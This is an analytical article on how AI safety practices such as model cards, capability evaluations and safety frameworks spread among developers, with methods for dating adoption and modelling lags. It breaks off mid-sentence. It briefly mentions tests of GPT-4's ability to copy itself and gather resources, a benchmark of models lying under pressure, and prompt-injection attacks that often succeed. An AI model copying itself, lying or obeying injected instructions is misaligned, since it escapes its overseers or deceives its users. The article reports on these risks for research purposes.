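# How safety practices spread among AI developers: who adopts first, who follows, how late and why

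## What it means for a safety practice to spread

AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose models, differ in what they do about safety and how much of it they disclose. Some test whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons and publish the results, while others release a model with only a few lines of disclaimer. A safety practice is a repeatable safeguard or disclosure that a developer either has or lacks. Many such practices started at one company, or with one group of researchers, and appeared elsewhere months or years later. It is harder to tell whether the early companies influenced the later ones' decisions. The theory on this question comes mostly from political science, where scholars have studied how laws spread between cities and states since the 1960s.

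### The practices and the companies

A model card is a document, published with a model, that reports the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in 2019. A system card also covers the product around the model, including its filters and other safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023, and system cards can now exceed a hundred pages. A developer can publish a card without reporting much in it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models whose parameters anyone can download, found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, with no account of how the model was tested or where it failed.

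A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that itself tests models, describes how Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. It also measured how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. The first evaluation of this kind is hard to identify because a company can test a model without telling anyone. In an early public case, a team at the Alignment Research Center (the team later became METR) tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources.

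A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply when tests find particular capabilities. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the steps in a typical framework. The company works out how its systems could lead to catastrophe, chooses evaluations that would detect the relevant capabilities, decides in advance which safeguards each level of capability requires, and sets up a way to hold itself to these commitments. Usually the framework also sets red lines, which are levels of risk at which the company must stop scaling or deploying a system until it has worked out how to make it safe. Anthropic developed the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, with METR and published it in September 2023 (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). OpenAI calls its version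 a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own a Frontier Safety Framework. Meta has renamed its Frontier AI Framework, which *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites in its October 2026 version as the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, along with some less expected companies, such as the South Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati group G42. The French developer Mistral was not on the list, and neither was any Chinese company. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi).

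### Order, influence and effect

To say that safety practices "spread" could mean only that developers adopt them in a regular order, some reliably early and others reliably late, with measurable lags between them. A list of adoption dates is enough to check this. The sceptical essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Anthropic was the first to adopt a safety framework and Meta followed 17 months later.

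Diffusion is the stronger claim that one developer's adoption changes the chance that another adopts. Adoption dates alone cannot establish this, because developers can adopt a practice one after another without influencing each other. *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the research on countries, reports a consensus that diffusion is a consequence of interdependence. Gilardi (2016) therefore treats the process, more than the outcome, as the object of study. Growing similarity between governments' policies may be a reason to look for diffusion, but it is not itself diffusion.

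Safety frameworks show why it is hard to tell whether one company followed another. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. A company that published just before the deadline may have been following Anthropic, keeping its promise, or both, since the promise might well have taken another form if no company had already written a framework. Similar wording is also weak evidence that one company followed another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which covers governments' public lists of their own AI systems, notes that registers may resemble one another because of diffusion, because officials face similar administrative problems, or because they have few ready categories for describing AI.

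The spread of a practice is also separate from its effect, which is whether it makes models any safer. A practice could spread quickly and do nothing, or work very well at two companies that developed it independently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. They also wrote that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm. Attackers who tried to slip malicious instructions into a model's input still succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. The number of adopters is therefore a poor measure of safety, though this doesn't show that frameworks fail, since the success rate had been falling slightly and nobody knows what it would have been without them.

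The word "leader" is also ambiguous. A capability leader has the most capable model, while a practice leader is the first developer to adopt a given practice and need not be large or famous. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published its framework in July 2024, well before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. By Alaga and colleagues' count, it was the fourth company to do so. A company can also be late with one practice but not with others. Meta took 17 months to publish its framework, yet in the study of open-weight model cards, its cards were among those with a higher density of safety vocabulary, while Qwen's were in the lower range. This density was more closely related to which developer made the model than to the model's popularity or technical characteristics. Counting safety words is a crude measure, but it is enough to show that Meta does not lag on every practice.

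### Why one adopter might follow another

The most useful account of how one adoption can lead to another comes from research on antismoking laws. For the years 1975 to 2000, Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, recorded when each of the 675 largest US cities restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or made cigarettes harder for young people to get. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether a government was more likely to act after its neighbours had. Shipan and Volden wanted to know why, so they distinguished four mechanisms.

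In *learning*, officials look at how a policy went elsewhere and adopt it if it went well. Success is hard to observe directly, so Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn, meaning the share of a state's population already living under such a law. When that share was ten percentage points higher, a city's odds of adopting were 49% higher. An AI developer learns when its staff add a rival's biology evaluations after seeing them catch a real problem.

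*Competition* slows adoption when a city could lose business to its neighbours. If a town bans smoking in its restaurants, some diners will drive to the next town. Cities were slower to adopt the law when more people, relative to the city's own population, lived nearby in places without it. An increase of one standard deviation in this ratio was associated with a 33% drop in the odds of adoption. Other cities' policies can therefore discourage adoption as well as encourage it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from a research centre on AI governance, describes a parallel among AI companies, some of whose frameworks let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

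*Imitation* is copying another actor in order to be like it, with little regard for the merits of what it did. In Shipan and Volden's example, a child jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. They measured imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had already adopted the law, and found that a city was three times as likely to adopt it if the bigger city had. A small AI developer imitates when it publishes a framework because the famous laboratories have one and it wants to look like them.

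*Coercion* comes from a higher authority. A state smoking law cut the odds of a matching city law by 26%, and a state law that barred cities from acting cut them by 94%, because these laws made city laws redundant or void. The AI example is California's SB 53, a 2025 statute that requires large developers to publish a framework. Coercion should have the opposite effect here and increase the number of adopters, because SB 53 makes adoption compulsory.

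Shipan and Volden concede that the four mechanisms overlap. When they put all of them into one statistical model, the coefficient for imitation fell by more than half, mainly because much of what had looked like copying a bigger neighbour was learning from cities in general. The remaining coefficient of 0.456 multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.6. Timing helps to tell the mechanisms apart, because a city that wants to look like its neighbour will do so soon or lose interest, while lessons and competitive pressures last. When the measures were lagged by two years, the imitation effect dropped by nearly half and the effects of learning and competition by less than a quarter. Larger cities also learned more and imitated less than smaller ones.

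It is doubtful how much of this carries over to AI. A dozen companies are a much smaller sample than 675 cities, and a company has no nearest bigger neighbour in the way a city does. The measure of learning is even harder to apply. Shipan and Volden could treat wide adoption as a chance to learn because cities rarely repealed their smoking laws and health research found that the laws worked. Neither condition clearly holds for safety frameworks.

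Sociologists use different terms for similar mechanisms. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become alike because of three pressures, including coercive and mimetic pressure. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organisations on which a firm depends. It includes Shipan and Volden's coercion and also, for example, a large customer's refusal to buy a model without a system card. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others that look successful when nobody is sure what to do. This is roughly imitation, with some learning mixed in.

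Normative pressure, which comes from professions, has no close match among the four mechanisms. People who have the same training, change employers and go to the same conferences spread a common idea of what a competent organisation does. In AI, the obvious example is safety researchers who move between laboratories. METR has also acted a little like a professional body, since it worked with Anthropic on the first framework and published a general proposal for such policies later the same month. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of AI start-ups, offers some evidence that the pressures reinforce one another. It found that practices took hold better inside organisations when regulatory and normative pressure pushed in the same direction. DiMaggio and Powell deliberately left market competition off their list.

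### What depends on the answer

People who work at or support the more careful developers often hope that a good example will lead rivals to improve. Alaga and colleagues reason that many AI companies want a reputation for responsibility, so public grades would make them want to be "best in class", and standards across the industry would rise as each tried to outdo the rest. This "race to the top" requires diffusion. If rivals would have adopted the practice anyway, because of a law or a summit deadline, then the careful developer took on the burden of going first without influencing them. Influence can also be indirect. Frameworks have informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York, so Anthropic may have influenced even indifferent rivals by giving legislators something to copy.

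The fear that one careless developer will make others less careful depends just as much on practices spreading. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Once one player acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do the same, apparently because playing safe was a greater disadvantage against an opponent who was gaining speed. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of a laboratory game, so it is suggestive at best. Outside the laboratory, Anthropic loosened its 2023 pledge to delay development that might be dangerous in February 2026, a change that The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) presents in the context of its race with rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the revision as an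 excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Developers' power to raise each other's safety standards and their power to lower them may not be equally strong. In the mathematical model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one laboratory cuts its research to the level that would be best for all laboratories together, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the result falls far short of what a common rule would achieve. But a laboratory gives up much more by slowing research than by publishing a model card. Practices that demand little may plausibly spread by imitation, while competition leads developers to abandon those that demand a lot.

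As of December 2026, no single published study appears to have dated each developer's adoption of several safety practices, estimated the lags, and tested whether earlier adoptions influenced later ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, but only at one point in time. The closest work is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks (43 files, including those that a company had replaced without a new version number) and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. A study of diffusion would need a dated record like this one, but Zhu's leaves out model cards and system cards, and it compares each company's framework only with earlier versions of the same framework.

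## Building a dated record from public documents

A dated record of safety practices is a table with one row for each pair of developer and practice. Each row lists the earliest date the developer could have adopted the practice, the date of its first qualifying document, and the dates of any later versions or withdrawals. Deciding which documents qualify takes most of the work, and some of these decisions change a developer's lag by half a year.

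### What counts as adoption

"Having a safety framework" is too vague a practice to date. A company may publish a framework, run the tests in it, and hold back a model because of the results, possibly years apart. Public documents show when a company published a framework far more reliably than when it acted on one, so publication is usually the practice to record. The definition must also specify whether publication has to coincide with a model's release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later, which would meet a requirement to publish a card but not a requirement to publish it at release.

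The coder should write the coding rule before reading the companies' documents, because a rule written afterwards can easily end up favouring companies the coder already considers careful. Under a workable rule, a document counts as a framework only if it covers severe risks from the developer's general-purpose models, states which capabilities or test results trigger safeguards, and applies to models the developer is building or already offers.

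xAI is a hard case under this rule. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which has the date 10 February 2025 in its file name, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. But xAI expected the policy to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and it left the thresholds as placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a virology test. It planned to release an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that xAI had missed the resulting deadline of 10 May, according to a watchdog group called The Midas Project.

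xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the version without "draft" in its title, is dated 20 August 2025. It covers models that xAI already offers and sets numerical limits. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

xAI's policy came 510 days after Anthropic's policy of 19 September 2023 if the draft counts, and 701 days after it if only the August version counts. The choice also decides whether xAI met the Seoul deadline of February 2025. METR (2025) included the draft when it counted twelve policies in March 2025. That is defensible because xAI had stated its intentions publicly and people could hold it to them, but a policy that covers no existing model does not yet constrain anything. It is safest to record both dates and run every later analysis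 with each.

Samsung and IBM raise a different problem, which is that a document can resemble a safety framework without being one. Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about AI that runs on consumer electronics, and it covers topics such as privacy, reliability and malicious attacks. Samsung's *AI Ethics* web page counts the framework's announcement in February 2025 towards the company's "Seoul AI Business Pledge". METR tracks the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Its running list of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Samsung and IBM separately from the twelve adopters. METR separates IBM because the company summarised its existing governance practices and did not publish a framework for severe risks.

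A coder who relied on document titles would give Samsung a lag of about 17 months. METR judged that Samsung still had not adopted in December 2025, which puts its lag at more than 26 months. METR seems right about Samsung, because keeping a phone's AI private and reliable is a different task from deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. IBM is a harder case, since a company could in principle manage severe risks through its general governance.

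### Who could have adopted

The record also needs a rule for who belongs in the at-risk set, meaning the developers that could have adopted a practice but had not yet done so. An obvious starting point is the list of companies that made the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, four companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them have frameworks on METR's list, six have nothing, and the other two are IBM and Samsung. All twelve adopters had published by March 2025, so half of the set adopted within 18 months of Anthropic's policy.

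That figure depends heavily on which companies are counted. Companies that promise to publish a framework are presumably keener on frameworks than companies that don't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. Five of them (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Writer) are neither among the twenty nor on METR's list of adopters. Adding them makes twelve adopters out of 25, which is fewer than half, so the data give only a minimum for the median lag.

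Companies also enter and leave the field. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November 2023, after Anthropic had published its policy. The lag to xAI's draft policy is about 15 months counted from Grok's release, instead of 17 counted from Anthropic's policy. Inflection AI, one of the six signatories with no published policy, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. If the coder keeps it in the set, it looks like a company that refuses to adopt, although it may have stopped competing.

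### Finding and dating the document

To find the first qualifying document, the coder works backwards from the current version through the company's website, its announcements and any archived copies. The date can come from the text, the file name, the file's metadata or a web archive, and these often differ. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a renamed version that xAI wrote to comply with Californian law, has the date 30 December in its text and 31 December in its file name. The next version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), has an "Effective Date" of 30 June and no publication date. A one-day difference is harmless, but a policy can take effect weeks after its publication, or before it.

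The only date in xAI's August 2025 framework is labelled "Last updated", which is more troublesome because an earlier final version might have existed. Çelebi's article shows that there was none on 14 May. If xAI posted the August file on the date printed in it, the first final version appeared between 14 May and 20 August, which gives a lag of 603 to 701 days. Press reports also need checking. Çelebi places the draft's release at "the AI Seoul Summit in February", but that summit took place in May 2024.

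Web archives, which save copies of pages on known days, can narrow such a range. The document appeared after the last archived copy of the page that lacks it and no later than the first copy that has it. The record should include both dates, because a single date in the middle would hide the uncertainty. File metadata is weaker evidence, because a PDF's creation date is the day someone exported the file, which may be before publication, or long after it if the company exported the file again. The date on a tracker's page can also mislead. METR dates its list to 8 February 2025, but the summary beside that date mentions xAI, whose draft has 10 February in its file name. Either METR updated the summary later or xAI released the draft before the date in the name.

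Companies sometimes replace a document without telling anyone. xAI's second *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) came ten days after the first, going by the file name. xAI still called it the first draft and included no note of changes, so only someone who had saved both files would notice the difference. The first version let only vetted users, such as safety auditors, get answers to certain dangerous requests. The second added an exception for information that is "already readily and easily available", for example through an internet search, and xAI kept this exception in August.

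Researchers can track edits by saving a copy of every document on the day they find it and using a program to compare new copies with old ones. Each changed text gets its own row, even if the company hasn't given it a new version number. The original adoption date stays the same unless the edit affects whether the document qualifies. Saving only links isn't enough because files move; xAI has hosted the second draft at two different addresses.

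Some publishers make this easier. The UK government's web page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists each change, including the addition of companies on 7 February 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has an entry also titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its editors give the date they collected their copy and note that a second editor has yet to check the summary. Both practices are worth copying. The entry also describes the commitments as proposed but "not yet enacted", which is a suitable label for a bill but makes little sense for a voluntary promise.

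The record should include later versions of each document because developers sometimes withdraw practices they have adopted. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, and dates each by month. That is precise enough for most purposes, though two versions are dated April 2026. A change of name, such as xAI's renaming of its Risk Management Framework in December 2025, should not count as a withdrawal. A developer can also withdraw a commitment but keep the document that contained it. In its February draft, xAI wrote that it would immediately notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. By August this had become "we may notify", if xAI judged it warranted. A record of frameworks would therefore list xAI as an adopter throughout, while a record of promises to notify the authorities would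 show that it adopted the practice in February and withdrew it in August.

### Four sources and what they measure

This record can build on existing work. Besides METR's list and Wan and colleagues' index, sources include the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has experts grade companies, and Free Systems' online collection, *Model Cards*.

| Source | Unit | Period | Coverage |
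|---|---|---|---|
| METR | A company's published framework | September 2023 onwards | Companies with Seoul commitments, twelve of them with frameworks |
| Future of Life Institute | A company's grade in each of six domains, from 37 indicators | Fourth edition, evidence to 3 June 2026 | Nine companies |
| Wan and colleagues | A company's score on 100 indicators | Third edition, December 2025 | 13 companies |
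| Free Systems | A model card or system card | April 2025 to September 2026 | 28 cards from nine companies |

METR's list comes closest to a record of adoption dates, but METR first posted it in February 2025 and so entered the earlier adoptions in retrospect. METR also offers to help companies with their frameworks, as it helped Anthropic, so it knows these documents well but is not a detached observer.

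The AI Safety Index assesses the quality of companies' safety practices. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' positions on a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, and it cites an archived copy. It then gathered public documents and sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. These averages don't show when a company adopted a practice, so the grading sheets, which list the evidence for each company and indicator, are more useful for a dated record.

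Wan and colleagues measure disclosure on a much wider range of subjects, including training data, computing power and the effects of a model's use. IBM could therefore score 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, even though METR counts no framework from it. A study that used one measure as a stand-in for the other would badly misjudge IBM.

The Free Systems collection is useful for comparing what model cards contain, but it is a poor guide to who published first. It begins with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, two years after the GPT-4 system card, and has nine cards from OpenAI but only one from xAI. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) describe condensing an early set of 22 cards, about 476,000 words including supporting pages, into trading cards. They call Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with any extensive model card. By that standard, xAI's adoption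 would date to August 2026, but a coder who counts short cards would have to look earlier.

### When the index changes and the companies do not

A drop in scores between editions of an index can reflect stricter criteria rather than less openness from companies. The mean score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, after Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. Stanford University (2025) reported the drop "with this change in criteria in mind".

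The set of companies had changed too. Four were new in 2025, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 mean is about 49, so roughly half of the 17-point drop comes from adding companies that disclose little. This comparison is rough, because the 2024 mean includes five companies that the 2025 edition did not score. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report on themselves also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to gather the evidence on six companies themselves, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

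The rise in the previous edition has a similar explanation. In 2024 the team that preceded Wan and colleagues began asking companies for reports, and the companies responded by releasing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They made some of those disclosures because they were asked. Some of the later decline reflects real withdrawals of information, regardless of the scoring rules. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

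The AI Safety Index changed less from its previous edition, since 35 of its 37 indicators come from that edition and only one of the seven graders is new. Still, xAI fell from a D to an F, for at least three possible reasons. Its conduct may have worsened. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may have lowered its grade, since both belong to a domain in which it received an F. It also did not answer the survey, though it had for every earlier edition, so the graders had less information, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, down from a C+, but the text gives it a C+, which would mean no change. The table appears to be right, because every other company has the highest letter whose numerical value its score reaches, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

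To tell whether companies changed, a researcher should compare the same companies on the same indicators, ideally with the same graders. Researchers can match companies and indicators when an index publishes its evidence for each indicator. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't remove the new grader's influence. Domain averages also hide reversals on single points, such as the weakened pledges to pause development that the institute reports at four companies.

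### Documents date disclosure

A developer may first document a practice years after starting it, because companies can test in private. In August 2025, for example, xAI wrote that independent third parties had already assessed its models' hacking abilities. Whistleblowing policies are also hard to date. The institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details through its survey or had published related material such as a hotline. A survey answer from 2026 does not show when the policy began.

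A company can also publish a practice before it starts following it, as xAI did with its draft, which came out before the company had any model to apply it to. Lags therefore measure the time between two disclosures. A lag overstates how far behind the follower was in practice if the follower was merely more secretive than the leader, and understates it if the leader tested privately for a long time before publishing. Where a company gives a date for its earlier private practice, the coder can record it in a separate column as the company's own claim. The institute concedes that it cannot verify such claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

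### Agreement between coders

Two people should code every case independently, because the difficult ones turn on judgement. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose one coder follows METR and finds twelve adopters among the twenty companies with Seoul commitments, while the other also counts IBM and Samsung and finds fourteen. They agree on 18 of 20 cases, so pₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would say yes in 0.6 × 0.7 of cases and no in 0.4 × 0.3, so pₑ is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.78, which most researchers would consider good.

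Both coders recorded xAI as an adopter, so the case counts as agreement when calculating kappa, even if their dates are 191 days apart. Agreement on dates needs its own measure, such as the median difference in days. The coders should also publish the cases they disagreed on and their reasons, because with so few companies, two or three of these cases can change the result.

Language models could do much of the reading. Wan and colleagues had to gather the evidence for six companies themselves, and they also used AI agents to search for material they might have missed. The agents found useful information but could not replace the human search, and people reviewed every item the agents retrieved. That work was done in 2025, and current agents can probably do more.

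It is easier to check whether a model has found a document than whether it has correctly judged that the document qualifies. A model used as a coder should get the same written rule as the human coders and quote the exact passage behind each decision so that a person can check it. Researchers should test the model on cases that people have already coded, including difficult ones like Samsung's, and record which model they used and when. Two runs of one model do not count as two coders, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Because the best models come from the companies under study, it would be a conflict of interest to let Claude alone decide when Anthropic adopted a practice, or Grok alone decide whether xAI's draft counts.

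## Measuring lags and modelling adoption

A follower's lag is its adoption date minus the leader's. There is more than one sensible way to count the time between the two dates, and some followers have no date because they have not adopted the practice.

### Three clocks for one lag

Suppose a practice leader publishes a safety framework in January, when its best model scores 60% on a biology test. A follower releases models in April, August and November, and the November model is its first to reach 60%. The follower publishes its own framework the next March. Its lag is 14 months on the calendar, three model releases, or four months counted from when it matched the leader's January capability.

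Measuring a lag in calendar time takes only two dates, so anyone can check it. But this measure ignores differences in how much reason followers had to act. A company whose models are two years behind the leader's can have the same lag as one whose models have been as dangerous as the leader's all along. For some companies, such as xAI, the lag also includes time before they had released a model.

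Measuring lag in releases suits a practice such as the model card, because a developer could publish a card with each release. But release schedules differ a lot. After a year without cards, a company that releases a minor version every month has a lag of twelve releases, while a company that releases one large model a year has a lag of one. The count also stops rising if a developer keeps its newest models for internal use, even though those models may be its most dangerous.

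Capability time is the fairest measure for safety frameworks and dangerous capability evaluations, since both exist for models that could do serious harm. It can be negative if a start-up publishes a framework before its models are close to the leader's. The result depends on the test used, since a follower may catch up in November on a biology test but in August on a hacking test. Using capability time also means assuming that the leader adopted the practice because of what its model could do. If the leader published in January only because its policy team had finished a draft, its model's score that month is a poor point from which to measure other developers' lags.

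It makes sense to always report the calendar lag and add whichever other measure of lag fits the practice. In the example, the follower lagged by 14 months on the calendar and four months in capability time, which suggests that it was mostly behind in capability and adopted the practice fairly quickly once it had a comparable model.

### Followers that have not adopted

In an invented example, three of four followers adopt 3, 8 and 17 months after the leader, and the fourth has still not adopted when observation ends at month 39. The three adopters have a mean lag of 9.3 months, which understates the average for the whole group because it leaves out the slowest member. The fourth lag is censored, meaning we know only that it exceeds 39 months.

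The Kaplan-Meier curve makes use of this partial knowledge. It estimates S(t), the share of followers that have not adopted by time t:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all adoption times up to t

Here d is the number of followers that adopt at a given time, and n is the number still at risk just before it.

| Month | At risk just before | Adoptions | Share not yet adopted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
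| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50 |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 × 1/2 = 0.25 |

The curve then stays at 0.25 until the data end. Nobody can calculate an ordinary mean lag for all four followers, because the fourth may adopt next month or never. But it is possible to calculate the average time they spent without the practice during the first 39 months. This restricted mean is the area under the curve:

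(3 × 1) + (5 × 0.75) + (9 × 0.50) + (22 × 0.25) = 16.75 months

That is nearly twice the adopters' mean. The restricted mean depends on the window's length (over the first 24 months it would be 13.0), so researchers have to state the window and use the same one for every practice they compare.

In this case, averaging 3, 8, 17 and 39 gives the same answer. The curve becomes necessary when followers leave the record at different times. Suppose a fifth follower stops competing in month 10, as Inflection AI may have done. Leaving it out still gives 16.75 months, and treating it as a company that refused to adopt until month 39 gives 21.2. The Kaplan-Meier method counts it as at risk until month 10 and then removes it. The curve falls to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the restricted mean is 19.0 months. This assumes that the departed company would have adopted at about the same rate as the companies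 that stayed, which is doubtful if struggling companies tend to neglect safety.

Dropping non-adopters shortens the apparent lag most for young practices. Ten months after the leader's adoption, the average can include only followers with lags under ten months. For the four original followers, the mean at that point would be 5.5 months. Averaging only adopters' lags could therefore make safety frameworks, which began in 2023, appear to spread faster than model cards, which date from 2019, because the slow adopters of frameworks haven't had time to adopt them yet.

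Some followers may never adopt. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025), a paper about policies in US states, describes "cure" models, which drop the usual assumption that everyone eventually adopts and estimate each unit's chance of never adopting. These models seem to suit developers that would publish a framework only if a law forced them to. But with only a handful of such companies, it is very hard to tell "never" from "late" in the data, and Mallinson and Jansa warn that a state predicted never to adopt may still do so once its politics change.

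### Modelling the monthly chance of adoption

A Kaplan-Meier curve shows how quickly a group adopts but not why some members adopt before others. Researchers usually investigate the reasons with event history analysis, which Berry and Berry (1990) brought to the study of policy diffusion in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*. They used one equation to test whether a state's own characteristics and its neighbours' adoptions explained its adoption. Earlier researchers had relied on one explanation or the other and rarely tested the two together, so they could mistake similarity between neighbours for influence.

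Their data had one row for each state and year from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first lottery, to 1986. Each row had a 1 if the state adopted a lottery that year and a 0 otherwise, and a state had no rows after the year it adopted. States that still had no lottery in 1986 needed no special treatment, because they had a 0 for every year. Only 3% of the roughly 900 rows were adoptions.

The equation estimates the hazard, which is the probability that a state adopts in a given year if it has not done so before. Berry and Berry found that the hazard rose with the number of neighbours that had lotteries, even after they accounted for income, public finances, religion and the timing of elections. By their estimates, a state with poor finances in an election year had a 2.1% chance of adopting if none of its neighbours had a lottery and a 30% chance if six did. For a state with average finances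 in the year after an election, six neighbours with lotteries raised the chance only from 0.1% to 6.5%. They took this as evidence that neighbours matter more when a state already has a motive to adopt. However, the difference follows from the S-shaped curve that converts the equation's result into a probability, since the curve is almost flat near zero, and the equation has no separate term for the interaction.

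For AI developers, a row would cover one developer and one month. Berry and Berry used a probit model, but the very similar logit model is easier to interpret:

logit(h) = a + b × traits + c × prior adoptions by peers

Here h is the monthly hazard, and logit(h) is the logarithm of the odds, h/(1 − h). The constant a sets the starting level, b measures the effect of traits such as the developer's size, and c measures how much the log odds rise with each peer that has already adopted. The four invented followers would give 3 + 8 + 17 + 39 = 67 rows. Three of those rows would contain a 1, so the average monthly hazard is 3/67, or 4.5%.

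Suppose a is −4, c is 0.5 and the traits are all zero. With no prior adopters, the log odds are −4, and the hazard is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8% a month. With three prior adopters, the log odds are −2.5 and the hazard is 7.6%. Each additional adopter multiplies the monthly odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Over a year, if nothing else changes, the developer's chance of adopting is about 20% in the first case and 61% in the second. We can't tell from the equation alone whether c reflects influence or some pressure that all the developers felt at once.

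The estimate of c also depends on how the researcher handles time. The number of prior adopters can only rise, and many other things have also risen since 2023, such as model capabilities. Without separate terms for time, c will absorb their effects too. Gilardi and Füglister's practical guide to these methods, *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (2008), mentions the simple solution of adding t, t² and t³ to the equation.

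A separate term for every month would be more thorough but would create two problems. Months in which nobody adopted drop out of the estimation, because their terms predict the outcome perfectly. And if every developer counts the same companies as peers, all the developers that have not yet adopted have the same number of prior adopters among their peers in any given month, so the monthly terms absorb the whole peer effect. A researcher can separate the peer effect from the effect of the month only if developers have different peers.

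A related mistake is to give a developer one status for the whole period when its status changed partway through. *Time-Varying Causal Survival Learning under Staggered Adoption* (Meng and Bojinov, 2026) illustrates this with the Stanford heart transplant programme. Patients had to survive long enough to receive a transplant, so anyone who counted them as transplant patients from the start wrongly attributed their survival during the wait to the operation. Early comparisons suggested that transplants greatly prolonged life. When researchers counted the waiting time as untreated, the evidence for this benefit was much weaker. Likewise, a study of whether the Seoul commitments sped up adoption must count a developer as a non-signatory in every month before it signed.

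Meng and Bojinov apply their method to lawyers at a firm with an in-house AI assistant. Among senior lawyers, those who had used the assistant became regular users of Microsoft Copilot at 1.51 times the rate of those who had not. Among junior lawyers, the ratio was 1.23. A similar analysis could test whether publishing model cards makes a developer quicker to publish a framework. It could not test whether practices spread from one developer to another, because the method assumes that one lawyer's use of the assistant has no effect on a colleague's use of Copilot.

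### Which peers count

Berry and Berry counted every bordering state equally. This was reasonable for lotteries, since people near a border can cross it to buy a ticket. AI developers have no borders, so the researcher has to decide how much each peer matters, usually with a weighted sum:

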